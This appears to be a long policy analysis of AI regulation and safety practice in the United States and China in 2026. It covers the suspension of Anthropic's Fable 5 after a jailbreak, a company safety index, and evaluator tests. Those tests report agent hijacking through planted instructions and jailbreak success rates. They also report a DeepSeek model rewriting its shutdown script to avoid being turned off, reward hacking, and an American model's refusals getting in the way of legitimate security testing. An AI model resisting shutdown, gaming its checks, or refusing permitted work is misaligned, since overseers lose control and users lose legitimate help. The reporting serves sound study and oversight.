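Under both laws, the developer decides which tests to run and how much risk to accept. The state can penalise a company for breaking its own published promises or misleading the public about them, but it cannot order the company to hold back a model. The fines are also small relative to the size of these companies. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, so bad publicity would probably deter it more than a $1 million penalty.

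### The attempt to override state law

The Trump administration regards state AI laws as a costly patchwork and has tried to replace them with a single national policy. Congress has the clearest power to do this, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most onerous. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a bill that would override conflicting state laws, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety. The law firm Lathrop GPM describes the June 2026 order as building on this one.

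An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state statute. A state law loses its force only if Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down. Until then, a developer that ignored SB 53 because of the president's order would still risk a fine. The order can influence states that have not yet legislated, however, because they have to weigh the cost of a lawsuit and the loss of federal money.

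### The suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse in hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Before the launch, Anthropic spent weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards with the American government, Britain's AISI and private groups.

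On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, whether they were abroad or in the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order could cover people in the United States because American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known use of American export-control powers of this kind.

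The letter did not explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later learned that the cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had jailbroken Fable, meaning they had found a way around its safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

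Anthropic and the administration disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the order withheld from Americans an ability that a Chinese company was already supplying. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding. In FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official instead attributed the order to the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Relations between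 the company and the administration were already bad. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

The government restored access in stages. On 26 June it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. That would suggest the original safeguards were not unusually weak, but CAISI's own findings would be better evidence than Anthropic's summary.

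Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, and staff and computing power to help test them.

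### The restrictions on GPT-5.6

OpenAI had GPT-5.6 ready while Fable 5 was offline. At the administration's request, it released the model on 26 June to only about 20 companies, all approved by the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI called this a voluntary, short-term step and did not want it to become the long-term default. In OpenAI's own tests, the strongest version, Sol, stayed below the company's "critical" threshold for hacking. It found the beginnings of attacks on the Chrome and Firefox browsers but could not produce a working attack.

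OpenAI may have had little freedom to refuse. Sources cited by Tom's Hardware said that Lutnick called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and warned him not to release the model to the public without approval. CAISI did more testing, with OpenAI's engineers in Washington to answer questions, and on 7 July the company announced that it would launch the model publicly two days later.

A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given the "green light". A White House official rejected the phrase, saying "No such permission is required or granted". A week earlier, however, Lutnick had written in a post that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

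The official also argued that the June executive order bars mandatory licensing, but the relevant clause provides only that the section on frontier models does not authorise a licensing requirement. A later clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including export controls. So the Commerce Department could restrict Fable ten days after the president signed the order without violating it.

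### Security powers without a licensing law

In the June episodes, officials stopped worldwide access to a model within hours, without an AI law. A conventional regulator might have needed months of hearings. That speed would have been valuable if the danger had been as great as officials feared. Anthropic itself believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it objected to the lack of a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

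Export controls are poorly suited to judging whether a model is safe, because they depend on who receives a technology and where. Under the order, Anthropic's own foreign safety researchers could not use Fable 5, but an American criminal could have kept using it if the company had been able to verify nationality. The government helped test the safeguards before launch but acted only after the model was on sale. A licensing law could have required a decision at the end of testing, with published criteria and a right of appeal.

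Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that officials had turned existing powers into "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, who once advised the Trump administration on AI, sees an informal licensing system with no consistent rules. Critics fear that officials could use it to favour some companies over others. There is no proof that politics decided the Fable case, but the administration would struggle to disprove it because the criteria are secret and the two sides had feuded before. The threat of another suspension also gives officials leverage over companies that depend on federal contracts or, like Anthropic, are preparing to sell shares to the public.

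### Bills before Congress

Several members of Congress want firmer rules. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department for the technology. The bill uses "superintelligence" in a much narrower sense than the federal testing center does in its new name. But the ban would also cover systems with certain "precursor" traits, and the magazine Reason objected in November that it would criminalize today's AI. Casar has since said his priority for the next Congress is a more limited ban, on AI that builds better AI.

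A less drastic proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would create something close to a licensing system. The bill, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would forbid developers to deploy the most advanced models unless they took part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would instead let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal regulations.

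None of these proposals is binding. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### How the American system compares with China's

In China, a company must file a public chatbot with the government before launch, and the pass marks for the main test are public. An American company can legally launch without permission, but if its model is among the best in the world, officials may ask it to wait while they apply unpublished criteria. The Chinese requirement covers far more products, most of them harmless, but it does not cover models that companies use only in-house. California requires large developers to report on the risks from those models.

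The United States also has a rule about what AI models say, but it applies only to models the government buys. In July 2025 Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order is hardly neutral itself, since it presents diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the ideology to avoid. A company that breaks the terms can lose a contract and may have to pay the cost of removing its system, but it can keep selling the same model to everyone else, whereas a Chinese company whose model gives the wrong political answers can lose the right to offer it to the public. The American order could still affect ordinary users if developers find it cheaper to adjust one model for all customers than to make a separate version for federal agencies.

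Neither national government has a binding test for frontier risk. American federal testers concentrate on hacking and on biological and chemical weapons, and pay less attention to loss of control, which TC260's latest framework describes at length. California's law covers models that evade human control and, unlike the Chinese framework, is binding, although developers write their own standards. American officials have also forced a model off the market because of its hacking ability, which the Chinese filing test does not measure. They had direct power over that model because an American company ran it on servers it controlled. An export order to Anthropic could not restrict Kimi K2.7, which could write the same attack code, according to Anthropic's tests.

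## What the companies do about safety

Neither country has a binding test for frontier risk, so developers mostly decide for themselves how thoroughly to test a model and what would stop them from releasing it. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) attempts to compare how they do this. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI, published this fourth edition in July.

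### How nine companies scored

The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, using company documents, research papers, test results, news reports and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six domains. One of them, Yi Zeng, runs an AI safety institute in Beijing, and the other six work in North America or Britain. Each expert graded only the domains that suited their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. A company's score in each domain is the average of the experts' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores. An A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F 0.

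"Risk assessment" covers the tests a company has run on its best model, not those it has promised. "Current harms" covers privacy, real incidents, military use and scores on safety tests. "Existential safety" covers plans and research for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities.

| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
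|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI (US) | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind (US) | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta (US) | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai (China) | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI (US) | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
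| DeepSeek (China) | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, a difference of about one letter grade. The American scores span 2.01 points, from Anthropic at the top to xAI at the bottom, which is almost twice the gap between the two averages. The Chinese scores span only 0.41, from Z.ai down to DeepSeek, and xAI scores below both Z.ai and Alibaba. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind account for most of the American lead on this index. The other two American companies average 0.99, a quarter of a point above the Chinese average.

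The gap between the American and Chinese companies also varies by domain, which the overall scores don't show. Converting the letter grades back into numbers gives a rough average for each domain. In risk assessment, the American companies average about 1.8, and all three Chinese companies got an F. In current harms, the domain that comes closest to measuring how products behave, the American companies average about 1.5 and the Chinese companies about 1.4. That difference is too small to mean much, since the letters are rounded and an F can stand for anything below 0.7. xAI and Meta pull the American figure down. Reviewers criticised xAI because people had used Grok to make sexual images of real people, including minors, and Meta for its record on children's safety.

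### What the leaders do that the others do not

The grades for risk assessment follow from what each company published about its best model. Anthropic had nine experts in biology and two in chemistry test whether Claude Opus 4.7 could help someone make known weapons. It also ran CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which a model has to reproduce flaws in real software. Z.ai also published a CyberGym score, 43.2% for GLM-5, but as a measure of skill, not as part of a risk assessment. The institute's staff found no published tests of biological, chemical or hacking risks for DeepSeek's V4 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max.

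All five American companies have a safety framework, and none of the three Chinese companies does. Outsiders can learn from a good framework who has the power to stop a release. According to the Future of Life Institute's winter 2025 AI Safety Index, Anthropic's chief executive and a designated safety officer decided whether to release a model, and their decision then went to the board and to a trust that helps choose the board. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group recommended whether a model's safeguards were good enough. Executives could reject its advice, and a board committee could overrule the executives. xAI's framework was much looser and allowed the company to release a model if the expected benefits outweighed a risk found in testing. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows whether anyone there has comparable power to stop a launch.

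The leading companies also have serious weaknesses. None ran a controlled trial of how much its graded model would help people cause harm, which is the most direct way to measure misuse. Almost none got a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that its own staff had been using the model widely for some time before outside testing finished. The best grade in existential safety was a D+, and one reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing the risks "sensible but entirely inadequate".

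The rankings can also change quickly. Since the winter edition, Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. Z.ai's grade had dropped from D to D-, and DeepSeek's from D to F.

### What the grades may be missing

Companies score higher on this index when they publish more, and Chinese companies publish little about frontier risk. Chow reports in *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks', source says* that DeepSeek has tested its models internally for such risks, but that Chinese companies, unlike American ones, do not announce their findings. If that is right, DeepSeek's F in risk assessment partly reflects secrecy. But one unnamed source is not enough to establish how good the tests were or whether a bad result would have delayed a model. Secrecy still harms safety, because people outside the company cannot find mistakes in tests they have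 never seen.

Testing by Chinese state institutes is also easy to overlook. The indicator for dangerous abilities relies on documents that developers publish with their models, so it would not include CAICT's tests of 15 coding models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. Some of CAICT's other work would probably not have improved the grades anyway. CAICT and Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, examined the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 writes out before answering. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that 6% of these reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, which the testers called a new type of content security risk. This work tested content safety, so it would not have given an American reviewer any evidence on biological weapons.

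Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the institute's survey. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, and neither did two companies from outside China, xAI and Mistral. Answering the survey is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. Others are whether a company reports to a G7 process, has signed the European Union's code of practice for AI, or has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. Chinese companies have less reason to join the first two, and the third measures agreement with a political position more than how careful a company is.

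The institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell whether a company does little about safety or only discloses little, and that it has to assume that official reports are truthful. To limit bias, it gave the reviewers a summary of Chinese law and standards for each domain. It also explained that Chinese companies may make few voluntary promises because they deal with regulators in other ways, and that even draft rules can change what companies do.

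The recommendations for Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek nonetheless attribute their ratings largely to Chinese regulation and give the companies little credit for leadership of their own. They also describe leaving existential safety entirely to the government as "complete passivity". This is harsh but hard to dispute on frontier risk, because a company that does only what Chinese rules require will not test for dangerous abilities. The motive makes no difference to users who want AI-generated images labelled, since they get the labels whether the developer acts from conviction or because the law requires it.

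The results also depend on which companies the institute chose. It selected them partly from a public ranking of models on 11 April, and left out Moonshot, ByteDance and Tencent. DeepSeek had no model near the top of that ranking, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of the company's continued investment. Without DeepSeek, the Chinese average would rise from 0.74 to 0.88, still far below Google DeepMind's score. But three companies are a weak basis for judging a whole country, especially when they don't include the maker of the best open-weight model.

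### What the companies promised

Sixteen companies, including Z.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a framework for judging and reducing severe risks. By December 2025 twelve companies worldwide, none of them Chinese, had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the testing group METR.

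At least eight of the twenty signatories, including Mistral, had not done what they promised. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes compliance worldwide as patchy but adds that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the commitments. Z.ai still had no public framework in June 2026. The American companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published frameworks, but all four have weakened earlier pledges to pause.

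Chinese companies also made promises in the *anquan* pledge, which an industry alliance under CAICT released in December 2024 with 17 signatories. The first five points cover safety teams, safety testing, data security, infrastructure security, and openness about models. In the sixth, the companies promised to advance research on frontier safety. CnAISDA, the Chinese network of AI safety institutions, presented a revised version at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) compares the two versions. The sixth point now also covers preventing risks in "frontier fields" and assessing how people might abuse AI in high-risk settings, but it no longer mentions agents or robots and does not define the risks. A new seventh point commits companies to international dialogue.

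Five companies joined at that stage, including the phone maker Honor and the telecoms company ZTE. It is less clear whether DeepSeek stayed. AI Frontiers reported that it was absent from the second round, while the Future of Life Institute lists it as a signatory of the July 2025 version. Concordia AI says the five newcomers joined the original 17, which would also include DeepSeek.

Nobody can say with much confidence which companies have kept these promises. CAICT set up a website that summarises 43 common ways of carrying them out, but Concordia AI found the summaries too generic to reveal much about any one company. As Concordia AI describes them, the seven commitments do not require a company to decide how dangerous a model must be before the company holds it back. A reviewer for the safety index dismissed the commitments themselves as generic.

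There is some evidence on the first promise, to have a safety team. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it had 20 to 30 technical staff working on safety in three teams, but preferred not to disclose the teams' exact tasks. Alibaba has people working on the safety of its Qwen models and a separate security team for the company. Z.ai also had a written policy of telling the regulator, though not the public, if testing showed that a model exceeded its threshold for unacceptable risk. At that time, OpenAI had no written duty to tell any outside body in the same situation. As written, Z.ai's policy was stronger on this point, but Z.ai has not published a framework that would let outsiders judge the threshold.

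### A Chinese framework from outside the companies

In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute that builds its own models, and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, the closest Chinese equivalent to an American safety framework. It covers hacking, biological and chemical risks, and manipulation. It also covers several ways people could lose control of AI: it could do AI research without supervision, deceive its developers, copy itself or collude with other AI systems.

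The framework sets a red line for these risks, which a model must not cross, and an earlier warning sign. A developer identifies the risks, tests the model against both levels, adds protections where needed and assigns responsibility for the decision. The approach follows from what the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, calls the "45-degree law", which holds that safety and capability should improve at the same rate, forming a diagonal line when one is plotted against the other.

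The two organisations also tested 18 Chinese and foreign models against these levels, using software from Britain's AISI. According to AI Frontiers, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark sees their methods and choice of risks moving closer to British and American practice. This is good evidence that Chinese researchers understand frontier risk much as their Western colleagues do, but weaker evidence about Chinese companies, which did not write the framework and have no duty to follow it.

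The laboratory's position limits what it can do about that. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Paul Triolo regards it as perhaps the most technically capable institution in China for evaluating frontier models, partly because it trains such models itself. But training them also means it would be judging its competitors. Triolo found little public evidence that it has legal authority to demand a model from Alibaba or DeepSeek before launch, or that its findings automatically affect regulatory approval.

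### Safety work at ByteDance and DeepSeek in 2026

ByteDance formed two units in 2026 with similar names but different jobs. The first, a department for AI data and safety, became public in August. It grew out of a team that supplied data for the company's models. The tasks listed in TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) mostly involve finding, generating, cleaning and checking training data, so the department should not be counted as a frontier safety team.

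The second is closer to the American model. In October, ByteDance's research unit Seed announced a team called Alignment & Preparedness and began recruiting ten researchers for Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. The team will work on safety training, automated searches for weaknesses, tools for monitoring models, and test environments for agents. An internal email also mentioned preventing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and working with outside evaluators, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026). Chinese media described the team as the first separate department of its kind at a frontier developer in China. Z.ai's safety staff, by comparison, included people from the team that handles the later stages of model training.

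Ten researchers is a small team for a company of ByteDance's size. The more striking promise, reported in AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026), is that the team will get computing power comparable to that of the teams building frontier models. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether ByteDance keeps that promise. A public safety framework, or a test report published with its next major model, would be better evidence than the announcement.

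The DeepSeek safety work reported in 2026 was more technical. In October, Concordia AI drew attention to the company's methods for limiting reward hacking in agents. In reward hacking, a model learns to score highly by exploiting a flaw in how its work is marked, for example by tampering with the tests that check its code. Developers have commercial reasons to prevent this, since customers have no use for an agent that fakes its results. They also have a safety reason, because reward hacking is an early form of the behaviour that worries people about loss of control.

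### What pushes a company towards caution

Customers create some of this pressure. Seed argued in its recruitment notice that safety would determine whether a company can deploy its models at scale. That is plausible for agents, because a business will hesitate to give software access to its accounts if the software might ignore instructions. Foreign customers are especially important to Chinese developers. Graylin found that chatbots and other text services earn them little at home and that growth comes increasingly from abroad.

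But customers can also ask for less caution. Anthropic lost a contract in its dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Yet between 2024 and 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all dropped earlier bans on military work. American officials accuse Alibaba and Z.ai of helping the Chinese military, which both companies deny.

Lawsuits are a stronger force in the United States. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over deaths that they blame on chatbots, and one suit alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards over time. A jury found Meta liable for $375 million in a case over children's safety. These cases give companies a reason to protect vulnerable users, who can be identified and whose families can sue. They give companies much less reason to guard against a pathogen that nobody has made yet, because it has no victims who could sue.

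The Future of Life Institute connects the fuller safety frameworks American companies have produced in the past year with approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic updated theirs in April 2026. California already requires the largest developers to have a framework, and Illinois has passed a law that includes independent audits. Companies also try to influence these laws, as OpenAI did when it opposed California's before it passed.

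A Chinese company has more to fear from its regulator than an American one does. Penalties can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, and officials can also suspend a service or have an app removed from stores. In July 2026, as China's rules on AI companions were about to take effect, Alibaba took the agent features of its Qwen service offline while it worked out how to comply. ByteDance then did the same with its Doubao chatbot, according to Trivium China's *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (2026). Few American companies would withdraw a popular feature so readily without a court order or a directive like the one Anthropic received.

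Such obedience makes companies careful about whatever the state has regulated. Graylin, who spoke to developers at the World AI Conference in July, reported that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as compliance and already find the rules burdensome. They gave little priority to loss of control. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Communist Party's aims for AI seriously constrain what companies and scientists can do. If so, the quickest way to change what Chinese companies test would be for the regulator to add frontier risk to the filing requirements.

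Investors have less obvious effects. Companies preparing to sell shares need revenue, which gives them a reason to release models sooner, but a serious accident could ruin the listing. DeepSeek is unusual because it is now partly state-owned and has no conventional business model. Graylin thinks DeepSeek's valuation depends on its standing as a national champion and on expected state support. Local governments, which also want stakes in AI start-ups, judge their leaders on jobs, business growth, innovation and social stability, so a mayor gains little when a company delays a model to test it for biological risks.

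Staff can press for caution only if they can object without losing their jobs. Anthropic and OpenAI publish whistleblower policies, while none of the three Chinese companies has a clear public channel for reporting AI safety concerns. But reviewers also criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee, and noted complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind. They also cited Alibaba's retaliation against an employee who had reported a sexual assault. There were no reported cases of any kind at DeepSeek or Z.ai, and the reviewers disagreed about whether to count that in the companies' favour.

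Several people Graylin met offered another explanation for weak testing in China. They said American chip restrictions leave laboratories with too little computing power to test properly. They have an interest in saying so because they want the restrictions lifted, but it may still be partly true, since computing time used for tests can't be used for training or paying customers. But much of what the safety index marks companies down for would take almost no computing power to fix. DeepSeek, for example, could publish a safety framework, name the person who can stop a release and open a channel for worried employees.

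## What tests of Chinese and American models show

A company can keep its own test results private, but once it publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can test the model. American, British and Chinese evaluators have done so. Most of their results suggest that it is easier to get harmful help from leading Chinese models than from the best American ones. The size of the gap depends heavily on how the evaluators set up the test.

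### DeepSeek's models in 2025

On 30 September 2025 CAISI, the American testing center, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* is the official summary.

One set of tests dealt with agent hijacking. CAISI describes this as an attack in which someone puts malicious instructions into the emails, websites or files that an AI agent reads as it works, hoping that the agent will obey them. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as agents running on the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

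Testers normally calculate a ratio like this by counting how often each model carries out the attacker's task, averaging the results for each group and dividing the DeepSeek average by the American one. The summary gives the ratio but not the two rates, so a ratio of 12 could mean 12% against 1%, or 84% against 7%. Most attacks would fail on either model in the first case, while in the second the DeepSeek agent would be too unsafe to trust with an inbox. If CAISI calculated the ratio this way, the American average cannot have been higher than about 8.3%, because no rate can exceed 100%.

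The summary also reports that when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, almost 12 times the American models' 8%. That one technique nearly disabled DeepSeek's safeguards. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives similar rates for detailed help with phishing, malware and other restricted uses, at 95 to 100% for DeepSeek and 5 to 12% for the American models.

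These results are more than a year old, and DeepSeek has since released much stronger models. The results are most useful as a baseline for the later tests.

### GLM-5.2 and the difference between a request and a task

CAISI published a fuller set of safeguard tests in July 2026, three weeks after Z.ai released GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the results as mixed.

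| Test | What CAISI did | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking with known attacks | Picked the most effective of 31 public attacks to use on an agent handling emails, calendars and documents | No attack succeeded |
| Hijacking with tailored attacks | Had an automated system search for attacks suited to each model | Held out longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as American closed ones |
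| Openly malicious hacking requests | Sent 30 requests, with and without a public jailbreak | Refused most of them in both cases |
| Building working attacks | Set 10 tasks involving flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome | Refused none |
| Sensitive biology questions | Measured how often the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether it was right | Answered more often than American models and less often than other Chinese ones |

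The hijacking results are clearly better than R1-0528's. They show that a Chinese open-weight model need not be easy to hijack, but they come from a different company's model, so they don't show that DeepSeek had fixed its problem. The evidence from tailored attacks is limited because CAISI used only one malicious task and ran the search five times for each model.

GLM-5.2 refused most hacking requests that stated a criminal purpose, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused when the testers gave it software with a known flaw and asked it to build an attack step by step. CAISI concluded that the safeguards do not fully prevent help with hacking unless the user makes the malicious purpose obvious. A real attacker has no reason to do that, but refusing every request to build an attack would also do some harm, because a security engineer might set a model the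 same task to test a repair.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, reached a harsher conclusion about GLM-5.2. The model refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which draws on a TechCrunch report. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

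CAISI's results suggest how to interpret SaferAI's. A model that refuses when someone openly asks for help with a crime can still fail every test made up of technical tasks, so a refusal rate means little without a description of what the testers asked. SaferAI's comparison also shows how cautious the American model, Opus 4.7, was. That caution hinders legitimate security work, and because of it SaferAI could not measure the model's skill with its hacking test.

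### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. CAISI and Britain's AISI tested the model together and published their findings on 23 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the safeguards did not stop the model from trying to build attacks or from carrying out offensive operations against a simulated network.

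The assessment has no comparable finding for American models. The testers had switched off the outer layer of safeguards on the American closed models to measure the most those models could do. The assessment therefore shows that Kimi K3's protections were weak against this kind of use, but not how much better an American model would have done with its normal protections on.

Weak safeguards matter more when a model is more capable. In a simulated 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best closed models. In a separate test on 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained the most serious kind of control over its target, while the best models did so in about 20 cases.

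UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. They tested it in a simulation with no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Real defences may make a large difference. In a Chinese study that Concordia AI summarised in late 2025, none of seven frontier models could get past protections such as web application firewalls, though those models were older than Kimi K3.

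Moonshot may also have tightened its safeguards since July. Concordia AI announced an item on Kimi's curbs on offensive hacking in its 29 October newsletter, so the July result may not describe the company's current service. Anyone who downloaded Kimi K3 in the summer still has the older version.

### What Concordia AI found

Concordia AI, which runs the first Chinese platform for monitoring catastrophic risks from AI, has found some of the same differences as American and British government bodies. A Chinese reader would have good reason to be suspicious if only those bodies had found these weaknesses.

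The platform covers hacking, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In each area, Concordia AI scores a model's capability, meaning how well it performs dangerous or related tasks, and its safety, meaning how well it refuses harmful requests or otherwise behaves as it should. It combines the two scores into a Risk Index, which rises with capability and falls with safety. A weak model can therefore have a low index despite poor safeguards, but a very capable model needs a high safety score to have one.

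*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* summarises the first report, which covered models from 15 developers up to the third quarter of 2025. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low indices in all four areas. Both families were also among the most capable, so their safety scores must account for much of their low indices. They were the only families that consistently scored above 80 out of 100 on a test of resistance to 31 jailbreaking methods.

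The other developers' results did not divide neatly by country. The indices of three Chinese families, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax, rose early in the year and then fell for hacking, biology and chemistry. Tencent's Hunyuan models became much riskier in biology. xAI's Grok, an American family, had the sharpest increase in loss-of-control risk.

In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. One likely reason is that developers know how to train a model to refuse a harmful request, and customers and regulators can easily check whether it does. It is harder to check whether a model is honest about its own actions. In the 2025 report, only four models scored above 80 on a test of honesty, and 30% scored below 50.

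In a further update in August, Concordia AI reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The index combines scores for capability and safeguards, so it could have risen even if safeguards improved, as long as capability grew faster. A change in the tests may also explain part of the rise, since Concordia AI launched a new version of the platform in July.

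### A test that DeepSeek paid for

Four months after the AI Safety Index gave DeepSeek a failing grade for risk assessment, the company had an outside assessment, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). DeepSeek paid a fee agreed in advance and had no say over the tests or the findings. Concordia AI compared the model with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the model's own April predecessor.

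V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were below those of the best closed and open-weight models in all five areas tested: hacking, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It did better than human experts on some biology tests, and Concordia AI thought it might make certain laboratory tasks easier for people who lacked the knowledge.

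Concordia AI found V4 Pro substantially safer than its predecessor, but still easy to jailbreak. When attackers adapted their jailbreaks to the model's responses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Adding guardrails, a further layer of protection around the model, improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. With the guardrails on, V4 Pro was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. Those were other Chinese models, since GPT-5.6 Sol is closed.

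In the most alarming result, the model rewrote the shutdown script to avoid being turned off in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. The 40% figure calls for caution, because the model often recognised that it was in a test. Concordia AI otherwise found that the model had limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act secretly over a long period.

### CAICT's tests of coding models

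In 2025, CAICT, a Chinese state body, tested 15 Chinese coding models and rated only four as low risk or controllable. It tested no American models, so the results cannot show whether those are safer. The results are still useful because a state body found and published weaknesses in leading Chinese developers' products.

Concordia AI reports that when people without expertise asked for attack code, 9.5% of the outputs could have caused real harm without changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of advanced attempts to get around their safeguards. They resisted 53.7% of testers' requests to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose.

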